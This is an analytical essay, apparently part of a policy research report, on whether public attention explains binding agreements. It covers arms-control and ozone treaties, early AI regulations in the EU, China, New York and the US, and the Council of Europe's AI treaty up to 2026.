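- **16 May 1985:** The journal *Nature* publishes the British discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica.
- **Late 1986:** Negotiations on a protocol with binding limits begin.
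- **16 September 1987:** Governments sign the Montreal Protocol.
- **1 January 1989:** The Protocol enters into force.

The ozone hole was discovered eight weeks after the Vienna Convention, so it can't explain that agreement. The discovery came 28 months before the Montreal Protocol, and accounts of its influence on the Protocol conflict. IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* gives the usual view that the hole spurred governments on. Militello's *The Battle of Montreal* (2019) calls its effect on the talks negligible. In testimony to a Senate committee, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, said that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly, possibly with natural causes, and that most governments and peoples were "unaware or indifferent". Benedick had some reason to stress his side's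 foresight, and delegates may have worried about the hole even though they left it out of their official arguments. His account still makes it hard to believe that worldwide public alarm forced the agreement.

Public alarm came earlier in the United States. According to *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, spray cans became a major political issue there in the mid-1970s, and Congress gave regulators the power to act before the science was settled. That law later changed what American companies wanted. An alliance of about 500 CFC producers and users formed in 1980 to fight regulation, but in 1986 it came out in favor of an international agreement. Militello attributes the switch partly to bad publicity and partly to the expectation that a treaty would be milder than domestic law. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, finds the same change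 at large chemical companies such as DuPont, which went on to compete for the market in substitutes.

European producers resisted controls for longer. The European Community was the main opponent of controls, and Benedick's team once found an official Community instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer. The Protocol therefore nearly refutes the opposition version of the claim, which is that only attentive voters can outweigh organised companies. It does not fully refute it because American industry had changed sides, partly because of public attention a decade earlier.

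Few companies made CFCs, so governments could track production and trade without sending inspectors everywhere. The 1987 Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. The firmest evidence came after the signing, when an international panel reported in March 1988 that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were involved. This evidence strengthened the treaty, and governments later tightened its limits and extended them from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

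### Blinding lasers and landmines, 1995 to 1997

In 1995 and 1996, one conference considered both blinding lasers and landmines. It was reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty in force since 1983 to which states can add protocols (Goldblat, *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*). The conference banned the lasers in its first session but never agreed to ban the mines.

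Few people were following the issue when blinding laser weapons were banned in 1995. The United States had at least ten programmes for tactical laser weapons, and Human Rights Watch reported that year that the American public and most of Congress did not know about most of them. The pressure for a ban came from Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. *Unnecessary Suffering, The Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons* (Carnahan) reports that in May 1995 the Red Cross publicly denounced a specific method of warfare for the first time. Senior officials in the Clinton administration then overturned a policy that *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) describes as 22 years old. On 1 September William Perry, the defence secretary, prohibited lasers designed to blind permanently, and on 13 October the Vienna conference adopted a protocol to the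 same effect.

The United States gave up little under the ban on blinding lasers. The Pentagon cancelled a laser gun after spending $23 million on it. In The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*, its spokesman said the weapon had little real value and a backpack so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. The ban has no inspection system and covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep lasers for finding ranges and guiding bombs. The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, and the Red Cross said it was the first time states had outlawed a weapon before its first battlefield use since they banned exploding bullets in 1868. Human Rights Watch now cites the protocol as a precedent for banning fully autonomous weapons. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a military that expects autonomous weapons to win battles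 would give up much more than the Pentagon did.

The landmine ban followed a mass campaign. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and in January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, drew worldwide press coverage by visiting a minefield in Angola. But armies valued mines, and the conference reviewing the existing rules on them worked by consensus, so any reluctant government could block a ban. It ended in May 1996 with only new restrictions. In October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed it by inviting willing governments to return to Ottawa and sign a full ban by the end of 1997, and 122 signed in December of that year.

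Canada had accepted fewer members in return for a stricter treaty. President Clinton wanted an exception for Korea, where mines help to defend the border with the North, and he refused to sign when the other governments rejected it. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out. Parties report each year on their stockpiles and can ask for a fact-finding mission, but there is no permanent inspection body. The treaty entered into force in March 1999, and its members have destroyed more than 50 million stored mines. As fear of a Russian attack made giving up mines seem riskier, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave, and their withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026.

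### Attention against cost and verification

| Agreement | Public attention during the talks | Cost to the major powers | Ability to detect cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | High | Very high | Only with inspections that Stalin opposed | No treaty |
| Test ban | High | Low | Good | In force, with testing moved underground |
| Biological weapons | Low, after an earlier controversy | Low for the United States | Poor | In force, with Soviet violations |
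| Montreal Protocol | Low in most countries | High at first, then falling | Fairly good | In force and strengthened |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Low | Poor | In force |
| Landmines | High | High | Limited | In force without the United States, Russia or China |

Public attention was not enough to produce a treaty in 1946, and countries agreed on one without it in 1995. The cases are still consistent with the claim that attention from ministers and officials is enough, because Nixon and Perry both made decisions that led to treaties. Neither had to fear a catastrophe to do so, only to conclude that the weapon was not worth keeping.

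What the major powers had to give up fits the results better than public alarm does. They accepted bans on things they could do without, and blocked or stayed out of agreements on weapons they valued. Verification seems to matter most when cheating would be dangerous. Governments banned biological weapons and blinding lasers with almost no way to check compliance, but neither Washington nor Moscow would give up atomic bombs on trust. If AI leaders believe that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, an AGI treaty would resemble the atomic case more than the laser one.

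Attention also affects these factors, though. Protest over fallout made atmospheric testing politically riskier, and the American spray-can scare of the 1970s led to laws that later made a treaty attractive to industry. Attention may work slowly, by changing what governments and companies stand to lose, and comparing levels of attention only at the time of signing would miss this effect.

Six chosen cases cannot show how often alarm leads to treaties. They are famous, and five of them ended in agreement. They leave out failures such as the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which brought hundreds of thousands of people to New York in June 1982 but did not win a freeze. It is also easy to judge that a treaty required little sacrifice once governments have agreed to it. A fairer test would estimate the sacrifice from documents written before the talks. For biological weapons, the National Security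 Council's 1969 review makes this possible.

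## AI rules written before ChatGPT, 2017 to 2022

Governments began writing binding rules for AI several years before ChatGPT brought it to most people's notice. Their drafts show what officials wanted before the 2023 surge in attention could influence them. The five main rules were at different stages when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

| Rule | First official step | Status on 30 November 2022 | Took effect | Stakes its backers named |
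|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | July 2019 pledge | Proposal under negotiation | In stages from August 2024 | Safety, rights, the single market |
| China, recommendation algorithms | December 2020 party plan | In force | 1 March 2022 | Control of content, treatment of users and workers |
| China, synthetic media | December 2020 party plan | Issued, not yet in force | 10 January 2023 | Fraud, false news, social stability |
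| New York City, hiring algorithms | February 2020 bill | Adopted, not yet in force | 1 January 2023 | Discrimination |
| US chip export controls | March 2021 commission report | In force | October 2022 | Chinese military power, human rights abuses |

### The European Commission's proposal

In October 2017 the European Council, where EU heads of government meet, called for "a sense of urgency" about trends such as AI. In June 2018 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, appointed 52 experts to advise it on ethics. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for Commission president, promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days in office. In that time the Commission published only a policy paper, in February 2020. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law and attached its own draft. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*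 presents the proposal of 21 April 2021 as fulfilling von der Leyen's pledge and responding to the European Council and Parliament. Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton were the responsible commissioners, and Gabriele Mazzini, a Commission lawyer, led the drafting.

Voters had little to do with the EU's AI rules. In the regular Eurobarometer surveys, people picked the most important issues from a list that did not include AI. The Commission's public consultation drew 1,215 contributions, 406 of them from individuals, in a union of about 447 million people.

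The memorandum lists safety and fundamental rights as stakes, along with legal certainty for investors and a single market for AI products. Some member states were already considering national rules, and the Commission feared that these would divide the market. The proposal's main legal basis was the EU's power to harmonise market rules. The Commission would have had this market motive even if it had not thought AI especially dangerous, so the proposal is weaker evidence of concern about AI than its title suggests.

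The European Commission knew about AGI when it drafted the AI Act. One of the 52 experts advising it was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded research on extinction risk. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 mentioned AGI in a footnote on possible long-term concerns and added that many people thought it unrealistic. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed duties on systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It had no rules for general-purpose models; negotiators added those later. The Commission came closest to addressing loss of control when it mentioned AI's unpredictability and "partially autonomous behaviour". Governments had raised these traits because they made fundamental rights harder to enforce.

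Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts that business will benefit from rules that voters ignore, and parts of the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act fit this prediction. Most providers of high-risk systems would have checked their own compliance, using standards from private bodies in which companies do much of the work. But the proposal included fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, which went far beyond the EU's voluntary guidelines of 2019.

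### China's rules on algorithms and synthetic media

China's leaders took up AI early. In July 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a timetable for laws and ethical norms. Xi Jinping presided over a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018. But the first binding rules came from a narrower worry that commercial algorithms were deciding what people read. In September 2017 the party newspaper *People's Daily* published commentaries attacking the news app Toutiao, and in April 2018 regulators made its owner, ByteDance, close a popular joke-sharing app.

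In December 2020 a Communist Party plan for law-based government called for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft on recommendation algorithms in August 2021. The regulator, headed by Zhuang Rongwen, issued the final version with three other agencies at the end of the year. Legal scholars contributed ideas, including Zhang Linghan, who had written about how to hold platforms responsible for their algorithms. The rules require companies to promote "mainstream" values and to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Companies must also register any algorithm that could sway public opinion, and the regulator published the first 30 registrations in August 2022.

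Public anger probably affected one part of China's rules on algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long report, widely shared online, on food couriers who broke traffic laws to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. The rules that followed require platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when they use algorithms to assign work. Chinese officials can respond to an outcry without facing an election, so the public could have had influence even though electoral pressure was low.

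China's synthetic media rules have a similar history. A face-swapping app, Zao, caused a privacy scandal in 2019. The regulator published a draft in January 2022, issued the final rules on 25 November, five days before ChatGPT's release, and made them public on 11 December. Providers must label synthetic content, verify users' identities, and make sure people have agreed before anyone edits their faces or voices. The definition included software that writes text and holds conversations, so the rules covered chatbots as soon as they took effect. Officials worried about fraud and false news had written a binding rule for a technology that few Chinese voters or ministers were yet thinking about.

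### New York City's hiring law

Laurie Cumbo, the majority leader of the New York City Council, introduced a bill on automated hiring tools on 27 February 2020. The council passed it by 38 votes to 4 on 10 November 2021. Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it, and it became law on 11 December. Under the law, employers may not use software to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for racial and sex bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

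Frida Polli, who ran a company that sold such tools, supported the bill, while some civil rights groups thought it too weak. This is closer to Culpepper's account than to a public campaign, since a seller with an audited product could gain from compulsory audits. The city's final regulations, issued in April 2023, covered only tools that carry more weight than any other factor or overrule human judgement. After enforcement began that July, a team led by Cornell University researchers checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the others were breaking it.

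### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The department used powers Congress had given it in 2018 and asked for public comments only after issuing the rule.

Congress had also created a commission on AI and national security in 2018, chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Its final report, in March 2021, urged the government to keep at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. Staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, had argued that the United States and its allies could use chips to slow China down. One of them, Saif Khan, later joined the White House staff. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, announced the change of approach on 16 September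 2022, saying that in some technologies the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Alan Estevez, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, was responsible for the rule.

The department said it acted because China was using advanced computing for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. Of the five rules, this one came closest to reflecting the stakes of AGI, because Sullivan wanted a lasting national lead. But he was talking about computing generally, and neither his speech nor the rule depended on the prospect of AGI. The Georgetown centre's founding grant came from Open Philanthropy, which also funds work on catastrophic risk from AI. Some of the people involved had therefore probably thought about AGI, but that doesn't show that AGI motivated the rule.

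The controls limited chip exporters but did not restrict what American AI developers could train. Nvidia, the main supplier, soon got around them by offering China a version of its chips with slower connections between them, and the department closed that gap in October 2023. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China a chip well above the original limits.

### Whether public attention reached Congress

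The accounts of how these rules were made give officials most of the credit, but they can miss a diffuse public influence. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for such influence statistically. He collected 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He then used keyword lists to identify three frames, which could overlap. The innovation frame covered growth and business, the ethics frame covered matters such as bias, privacy and safety, and the competition frame covered China, Russia and military power.

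The main model takes the form

*y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*x*ₜ + εₜ

where *y*ₜ is the number of AI tweets from Congress in week *t* and *x*ₜ is the number from the public in the same week. The error term εₜ follows a time-series model (ARIMA) that allows for trends and for one week's surprises carrying over into the next. Without that correction, any two series that were both rising would appear to be linked. The results show how many more tweets Congress sent in weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no relationship.

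| Subject | Usual weekly tweets from Congress | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Public attention therefore predicted congressional attention to AI in general and to its economic side. Many advocates of public participation expect citizens to have special influence on ethics. Schiff found no sign of it, but the result doesn't rule out an influence. The estimate for ethics is more than half the size of the overall one, and with about two tweets a week the test could easily miss a real effect. The competition result is much closer to zero, which fits the history of the chip controls, where specialists drove the policy.

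In the other direction, a similar rise in congressional tweeting was associated with only 2.4% more public tweets. Schiff treats this imbalance as a sign that the public leads. But percentages exaggerate it, because a few extra tweets are a large increase for Congress and a tiny one for the public, which posts about 31,000 a week. The p-values in the two directions are almost identical (0.003 and 0.002), as they would be if both groups were reacting to the same news. He also ran a vector autoregression, which predicts each group's attention from the previous two weeks of all three groups' attention. Public attention explained 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention, while Congress's attention explained almost none of the variation in the public's. This is better evidence of which group leads, although the method also has to assume which group moves first within a week. When he used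 only earlier weeks in the simpler model, the effect weakened and was no longer statistically significant.

Schiff's "public" is people who use the hashtag #AI, who are probably younger, better educated and more often male than voters in general, and many of whom may work with the technology. Barberá and colleagues (2019) compared a hundred policy topics and found that Congress followed attentive groups and its own supporters but not the general public. Schiff's result may be an example of the same pattern.

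The study cannot test whether AI rules depend on attention to the stakes of AGI. Its keyword lists have no term for AGI or extinction, and they would put a tweet about "human control" in the same ethics category as one about privacy.

The study also measures tweets, which, like hearings, don't commit anyone to a vote. About half the members who tweeted, 291 of 612, ever mentioned AI, which accounted for roughly one in 750 of their 1.1 million tweets. By the end of 2019, about half of Congress's AI tweets used the ethics frame. Yet the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill that would have required companies to check their systems for bias, never reached a vote. The main AI law that Congress did pass, on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, coordinated federal research and placed no duties on developers. Schiff had found something similar in his earlier study of federal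 documents, where nearly all the events and statistics that officials cited were about the economy or rivalry with other countries.

### Which states passed AI laws

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues counted 181 state AI bills between 2018 and 2022, of which 27 became law (*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, 2024). Some of the laws, such as Colorado's against discriminatory algorithms in insurance, restricted companies. Others promoted the industry, for example through a Utah programme linking universities with businesses, so not all 27 are binding rules on AI.

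Parinandi and colleagues estimated the odds that a state would adopt an AI law in a given year, using 15 characteristics of the state and period. They fitted one model to first adoptions and another that allowed repeated adoptions. Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with odds about 60 to 65% lower (coefficients of −1.04 and −0.93). Adoption was also less likely when inflation was higher. The odds were six to nine times higher in states where Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governor's office, but this result was significant only at the 10% level. Adoption was more likely in states with larger economies and in later years, but it was not associated with the legislature's average ideology or the behaviour of neighbouring states.

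Parinandi and colleagues suggest that in bad times lawmakers avoid a technology that voters associate with losing jobs. Another possible explanation is the pandemic, which cut many legislative sessions short in 2020, when unemployment peaked, and would have reduced lawmaking of every kind. The inflation figure is national, so it cannot explain differences between states in the same year. Fifteen variables are also a lot for at most 27 laws. The study doesn't measure public attention, and its account of what lawmakers feared is conjecture.

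On 32 final votes, Democrats and liberals were more likely to support consumer protection bills, while bills to promote AI showed no clear party pattern. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan, but by 2022 the average state vote on AI divided the parties more than the average vote on other subjects.

In *Making AI policy* (2025), a Niskanen Center podcast interview, Parinandi said consumer groups had pushed for the protective laws and large technology companies for the promotional ones. When asked about extinction and mass unemployment, he said legislators were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem".

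### What this means for the claim

AI laws do not always depend on voters' attention. China and the United States put binding rules into force, and the Commission completed a detailed proposal, while few voters gave AI any weight. The clearest case of the public changing a rule followed *Renwu*'s report on couriers, and only one part of that rule changed.

The general version of the claim fits the evidence better if attention from senior politicians counts. Von der Leyen, Xi and Sullivan all gave AI or advanced computing a high priority before their governments acted. New York City is the most likely exception, because its council passed a binding law during a pandemic and the mayor did not sign it. Cumbo could be counted as a senior politician, but she sponsored the bill, and counting sponsors would make the claim trivially true. The exception is also minor, because a local law with few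 visible effects is weak evidence about rules that cost developers a lot.

None of the five rules was about AGI, and none made developers guard against losing control of their systems. The AGI-stakes version predicts this, because no leader was paying attention to that danger. But this is a weak test. Few experts in 2021 thought AGI was close, so even well-informed governments had little reason to regulate it.

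Attention from a few leaders had the most effect where an agency already had the legal power to act. The Commerce Department issued its rule three weeks after Sullivan's speech, and the Chinese regulator completed its final text about a year after the party's plan. Von der Leyen needed the agreement of a parliament and 27 governments, and her pledge of July 2019 did not become binding law until August 2024.

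## The Council of Europe's AI treaty, 2019 to 2026

Officials at the Council of Europe also began work on binding AI rules years before ChatGPT. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. It is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU countries belong to it. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first international AI treaty that would create legal duties, opened for signature in September 2024. Two years later, too few governments had ratified it for it to take effect.

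### From study group to treaty

The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of national legislators, wanted a treaty that would cover AI systems throughout their life, apply to everyone involved with them, and include ways to enforce it. Leslie, Burr, Aitken and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law*, date the Assembly's call for a binding text to 2020 and count seven reports on AI that it had already adopted.

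The Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body of foreign ministers, made AI a priority in July 2019 and that September set up a preparatory committee, CAHAI, to study whether a treaty was feasible. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructed what followed from documents and seven interviews. The interviewees included a government negotiator, a European Commission official and two members of the bureau that steered the later negotiations. They spoke anonymously, more than a year after the talks ended, and may have made events sound more orderly than they were.

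In December 2020 CAHAI recommended a new binding treaty rather than a voluntary text or changes to existing treaties. Most of the 260 responses to a consultation the next spring favoured a binding instrument, but respondents disagreed about whether the treaty should regulate companies directly. In December 2021 CAHAI published the elements of a legal framework, which became the basis of the final treaty. The treaty's design was therefore largely in place almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

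A negotiating committee, the CAI, took over in January 2022. The European Commission deliberately slowed its work, because the EU's own AI Act was unsettled and EU governments had not yet authorised the Commission to negotiate. They gave that authorisation on 21 November 2022, nine days before ChatGPT appeared. Serious bargaining began only in spring 2023, which coincided with the surge in attention to AI, but Hoxtell's interviewees attribute the timing to the EU's mandate.

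On 18 December, the Council of Europe (2023) published the draft from the second of three readings. Negotiators finished in March 2024, and the ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May, according to the Council of Europe's treaty office. Governments began signing it on 5 September at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius.

### What the treaty requires

Governments that join the treaty must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. The Council of Europe's summary lists seven principles:

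- human dignity and individual autonomy
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- reliability
- safe innovation

Under the more specific duties, people must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information about an AI system to challenge decisions based on it. They must also be told when they are dealing with a machine. Governments must assess risks repeatedly, act on what they find, and allow for bans or moratoria on particular uses.

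Each government decides how to put this into national law. Hoxtell points out that the treaty creates no new rights and only applies existing ones to AI. A Conference of the Parties, made up of officials from the governments that have joined, will review how those governments carry out the treaty and make recommendations, but it will be unable to impose penalties.

The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and duties to them directly or address the risks they create through other measures. According to the Dutch government's treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the treaty to companies directly, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act.

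Commentators describe this arrangement differently. *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, counts regulation of the private sector among the treaty's distinctive features, while Hoxtell says the treaty exempts most private-sector activity. Hoxtell is closer to the practical effect, because a government that prefers its own measures also judges, at least at first, whether they are enough. But the treaty does not let any party ignore companies completely.

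The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Research and development is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would therefore usually not cover a company training a powerful model that it has not released, which people who fear losing control of AI consider one of the most dangerous stages.

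### How the exemptions got in

The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let governments opt out. The United States would accept only a treaty that left companies out unless governments opted in. President Biden could direct federal agencies by executive order, but Congress had passed no general law on how companies use AI, and his negotiators did not want to make commitments before Congress acted. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the Americans. The Commission gave way but secured a requirement that each government declare its choice. It could accept this because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway.

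The two sides reversed positions on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, so that a government that abused human rights, such as China's, could join only if it accepted limits on its security services. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and had just removed it from the AI Act, so the Commission had no authority to put it in a treaty.

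This result benefited companies, as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict, but lobbying at the talks doesn't seem to have produced it. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the firms that took part, and Hoxtell found that company representatives said little because they realised early that the treaty would place little burden on them. Their attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft appeared. If companies influenced the treaty, they probably did so earlier, in Washington, where Congress had not passed a law that would have let American negotiators go further.

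Campaign groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch had more to say but won less. They got a duty to assess AI's effects on human rights into the treaty, but failed to get it to fully cover companies and national security. Governments had kept them out of the drafting group and kept its documents confidential, partly because negotiating positions had been leaking. Since governments themselves limited what the public could learn about the talks, it is harder to treat low public attention as an independent cause of the weak text.

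### AI was salient, but the treaty was not

The treaty is hard to classify as either low-salience or high-salience because media and government attention to AI was high throughout the main negotiations, but few people seem to have noticed the treaty itself. Paul Meyer, a former Canadian disarmament ambassador, wrote in *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) that it opened for signature "with little fanfare". Presno Linera and Meuwese, in *Regulating AI from Europe* (2025), call it "lesser known" compared with the "well-known" AI Act.

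These are specialists' impressions, and neither includes a count of press coverage. Some journalists followed the talks. Euractiv, a news site about EU policy, reported in June 2023 that the United States was trying to water the treaty down, and Politico ran a hostile article in March 2024. When the ministers adopted the treaty, the Turkish broadcaster TRT World covered it in *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, adding that the EU's rules applied to powerful systems such as ChatGPT. This suggests attention among officials and Brussels reporters, but very little among voters.

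The 2023 surge in attention also seems to have added little or nothing to the treaty. Respondents to the 2021 consultation were already arguing about whether to regulate companies, and the dispute over national security came from the AI Act. Chatbots may have influenced the requirement for transparency about AI-generated content, though China had required labels on such content before ChatGPT's release. The final text is weaker on companies than what the Assembly asked for in 2020. That doesn't show that attention weakened it, because the American position rested on domestic law, but more attention to AI in general clearly did not produce a stricter treaty.

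The stakes of AGI had no visible influence on the treaty's text. In the preamble, the Council of Europe (2024) names discrimination, unlawful surveillance and censorship as dangers. A government could argue that human extinction would violate the right to life, and that the treaty's duty to assess risks therefore extends to AGI. But none of the principles or specific duties is aimed at loss of control. We would expect this if the AGI-stakes version of the claim were true, since the drafters were working on other dangers. It is still weak support, because they had settled on a human rights treaty before governments commonly debated extinction.

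### Signatures and ratifications

Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. For example, if the fifth ratification came on 15 November 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 March 2027.

The European Parliament approved EU membership of the treaty in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Albania signed on 15 June, bringing the Council of Europe's count of signatories to 21. In October the Dutch government's treaty database listed no further signatures or ratifications.

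| Signatories | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, on behalf of its 27 members | 1 | 1 |
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 15 of 19 | 0 |
| Other countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay) | 5 | 0 |

Some websites say that the treaty is already in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) said that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified it and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. According to the Dutch database, the United Kingdom and Norway have only signed. France has not signed separately, because the EU signed for all its members.

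The treaty is therefore not yet binding, so it can't count as an example of governments adopting a binding rule without much public attention. Even if it enters into force, it will change little for the EU, whose AI Act already imposes stricter duties.

### Jimoh's "expressive hard law"

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the treaty "expressive hard law" in an analysis that the Hungarian news site Portfolio summarised in September 2026. It is hard law in form because it is an international treaty rather than a code of ethics, but for now it works mainly as a signal, since none of its institutions have started operating. Governments that sign immediately gain a reputation for supporting the world's first binding AI treaty and a human rights approach to AI, while the broad wording means they don't have to change their own laws right away.

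Jimoh accepts that signing a treaty has some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, even before it ratifies. This obligation is narrow, and a breach would be hard to prove because the AI treaty leaves so much to national choice.

Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, was more critical when governments signed the treaty. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reports his view that the treaty was "not especially legally binding" because governments could choose how to apply it to companies. His criticism concerns the duties themselves, so it would still apply if the treaty entered into force. Jimoh's is partly about timing and would weaken once the Conference of the Parties began to meet.

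The treaty's vague duties explain why signing was easy better than they explain why ratification has been slow, since a treaty that requires so little should also be easy to ratify. Jimoh gives two reasons why governments might still not ratify it. First, ratification can require a parliamentary vote, consultation between ministries, a legal review and new national rules. Second, it would create the Conference of the Parties, which could over time develop shared expectations about what the treaty means. Governments that treat AI as a matter of industrial policy and national security may not want to lose the freedom to interpret the treaty themselves, especially if their competitors make no similar commitment.

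The second reason fits the United Kingdom or Japan better than Andorra or San Marino, which have no large AI industry to protect. Andorra and San Marino signed on the first day but haven't ratified either. For small states, limited legal staff and more urgent business seem likelier explanations than fear of the Conference of the Parties.

### Whether low attention explains the delay

Low attention could slow ratification because a minister gains little by spending parliamentary time on a treaty that voters have not heard of. But obscure treaties also meet little resistance, and the European Parliament's vote was not close. If low attention does delay ratification, it probably does so by leaving governments with no reason to start.

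Countries are often slow to ratify treaties on any subject. Dozens of countries signed the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime in late 2025, but it had three of the 40 ratifications it needs when FIRE's *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills* appeared in 2026. The EU took 20 months to ratify the AI treaty even though it already had a law that met the requirements.

The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention is a better comparison, because it also needed five ratifications, including three by Council members, to enter into force. It opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect 31 months later, in July 2004. By October 2026 the AI treaty had not yet taken that long, but only the EU had ratified it, whereas four states had ratified the cybercrime convention by the same stage.

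Part of this gap comes from the EU's role. Of the five states whose ratifications brought the cybercrime convention into force, four (Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania) are now EU members. The EU has joined the AI treaty on behalf of its 27 members, so together they count as one ratification. Because the EU does not belong to the Council of Europe, its ratification does not count towards the required three member states. Those have to come from the 19 members outside the EU, most of which are small and none of which has its own AI Act to build on.

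Politics also changed. Hoxtell found that competition and national security had overshadowed the early enthusiasm for binding rules, and thinks the United States is very unlikely to ratify under President Trump. The treaty can enter into force without the United States, but its absence gives other governments less reason to hurry. Like the military powers that accepted a ban on blinding lasers, the signatories gave up little by signing, but they also have little to gain from a treaty that the leading AI country may never join.

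AI has received plenty of attention in the meantime. When Portfolio published its account of Jimoh's analysis, a new public argument was under way about whether advanced AI could escape human control, yet none of the 20 countries that had signed individually had ratified the treaty. Alarm about AGI gives governments little reason to ratify a treaty about discrimination and surveillance, so the treaty's supporters would probably need attention to those dangers instead.

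## From ChatGPT to the Bletchley summit, November 2022 to November 2023

The Council of Europe had designed most of its treaty before the public began to notice AI. Government responses after ChatGPT's release show more clearly what attention can do, because all the governments saw the same product and heard the same warnings. Within a year, Britain had held an international summit and founded a testing institute, President Biden had signed an executive order, and China had put a new rule into force, but the US Congress had passed nothing comparable.

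### How far attention rose

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from those two months, by 1.6 million users in 117 countries. That is about 420,000 tweets a week. Schiff found 31,000 a week between 2017 and 2019, but counted only tweets with the hashtag #AI, which explains part of the gap.

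| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in legislatures worldwide (Stanford's AI Index) | 1,247 in 2022 | 2,175 in 2023 |
| AI bills in the US Congress | 88 in 2022 | 181 in 2023 |
| AI bills in US states | About 35 in 2022 | 191 in 2023 |
| Americans who had heard a lot about AI (Pew Research Center) | 26% in December 2022 | 33% in August 2023 |
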